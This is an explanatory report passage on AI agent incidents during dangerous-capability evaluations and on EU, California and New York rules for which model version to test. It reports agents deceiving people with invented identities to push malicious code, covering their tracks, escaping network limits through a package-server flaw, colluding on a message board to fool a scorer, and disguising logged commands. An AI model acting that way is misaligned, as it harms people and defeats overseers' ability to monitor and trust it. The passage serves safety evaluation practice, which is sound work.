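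Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

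In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

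The agents did not have to break out of anything, since AISI had given them the internet. AISI names several causes:

- The agents kept looking for ways to finish the task, and some of those ways involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no permitted solution. In other runs, however, agents had the instructions they needed and still went out of bounds.
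- Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, and AISI had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.
- AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet.

In response, AISI is building finer network controls into its hacking tests and will grant internet access only with a specific justification. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and live monitoring that can block actions. It advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do.

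### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had used a stricter set-up earlier that month, and it failed too. The company had turned off its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum hacking skill, but allowed network access only for installing software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

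METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of its analysis of over 1,000 very long transcripts, and the data was missing a small part of the activity.

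Impossible tasks also contributed here. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI later found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

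### Can a test be safe without hiding capability?

Network limits would have prevented most of what happened at AISI, but they can also hide some of the skill that evaluators switch off classifiers to reveal. Without internet access, an agent can't look up a known flaw or download a tool, as a real attacker could. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks with the internet and 45 without it. An evaluator who ran only the safer, offline test would report 45, and could not tell which of the 55 failures were due to a missing tool.

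Unlimited access can also make a score too high. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board had worked out the correct answers from code published online. They kept attacking because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so they could have passed without the hacking skill that each task was meant to test. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The disguises it saw were small in scale, but they make logs less reliable.

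A network limit makes a score more accurate when it blocks published answers and messages between agents, but makes it too low when it blocks tools that any attacker would have. Evaluators can reduce this underestimate by putting copies of common tools, manuals and lists of known flaws inside the test network. They can also log every blocked request, because if an agent fails without trying to reach the internet, the lack of access is less likely to be the reason. Any narrow opening left for tools must also be secure, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one.

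Monitoring lowers measured capability less than a network limit does, because a monitor that only watches leaves all of the agent's options open. Monitoring could still affect the score if the model notices it and behaves differently, or if the monitor stops a run. A stopped run leaves evaluators with the same problem as a blocked answer. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

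Telling agents to stay within the test takes even less effort. In a test of capability, this rules out little that the evaluator wanted to measure. But in a test of propensity, it changes the result, because the evaluator sees only how the model behaves after a warning.

Evaluators who want to measure dangerous skills should therefore switch off refusals and classifiers but keep the test isolated and monitored. Isolation and monitoring take time and money. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

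### What the law says about the version to test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most specific rules among the three jurisdictions considered here. Companies may follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they may also comply in other ways, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

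The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to several things that affect the choice of version:

- Their tests must bring out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and must match the tools and software that the model is expected to have in use.
- Their evaluation teams get access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.
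- They test how well the safeguards work, including under attack, in as much depth as their safety argument depends on them.
- They give the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited".

After release, an adequate number of independent evaluators must also get free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission exempts models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

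The code is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, with two differences. It mentions a helpful-only model with the condition "if it exists", so it does not expressly require a company to make one. Also, the comparison of risks goes to the AI Office, and that passage does not require anyone to publish it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* does not say whether safeguards should be on or off during testing. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, review whether their safeguards are adequate, and manage risks from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The words "capabilities" and "mitigations" suggest an interest in testing both what a model can do and how well its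 safeguards work.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains nearly the same list as California's law and likewise does not specify a model version. It calls for developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item, which California's law does not. Under the New York law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give outside testers an unguarded model without triggering the report required at deployment.

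So both states leave the choice of version largely to each company's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may test more thoroughly than their frameworks require.
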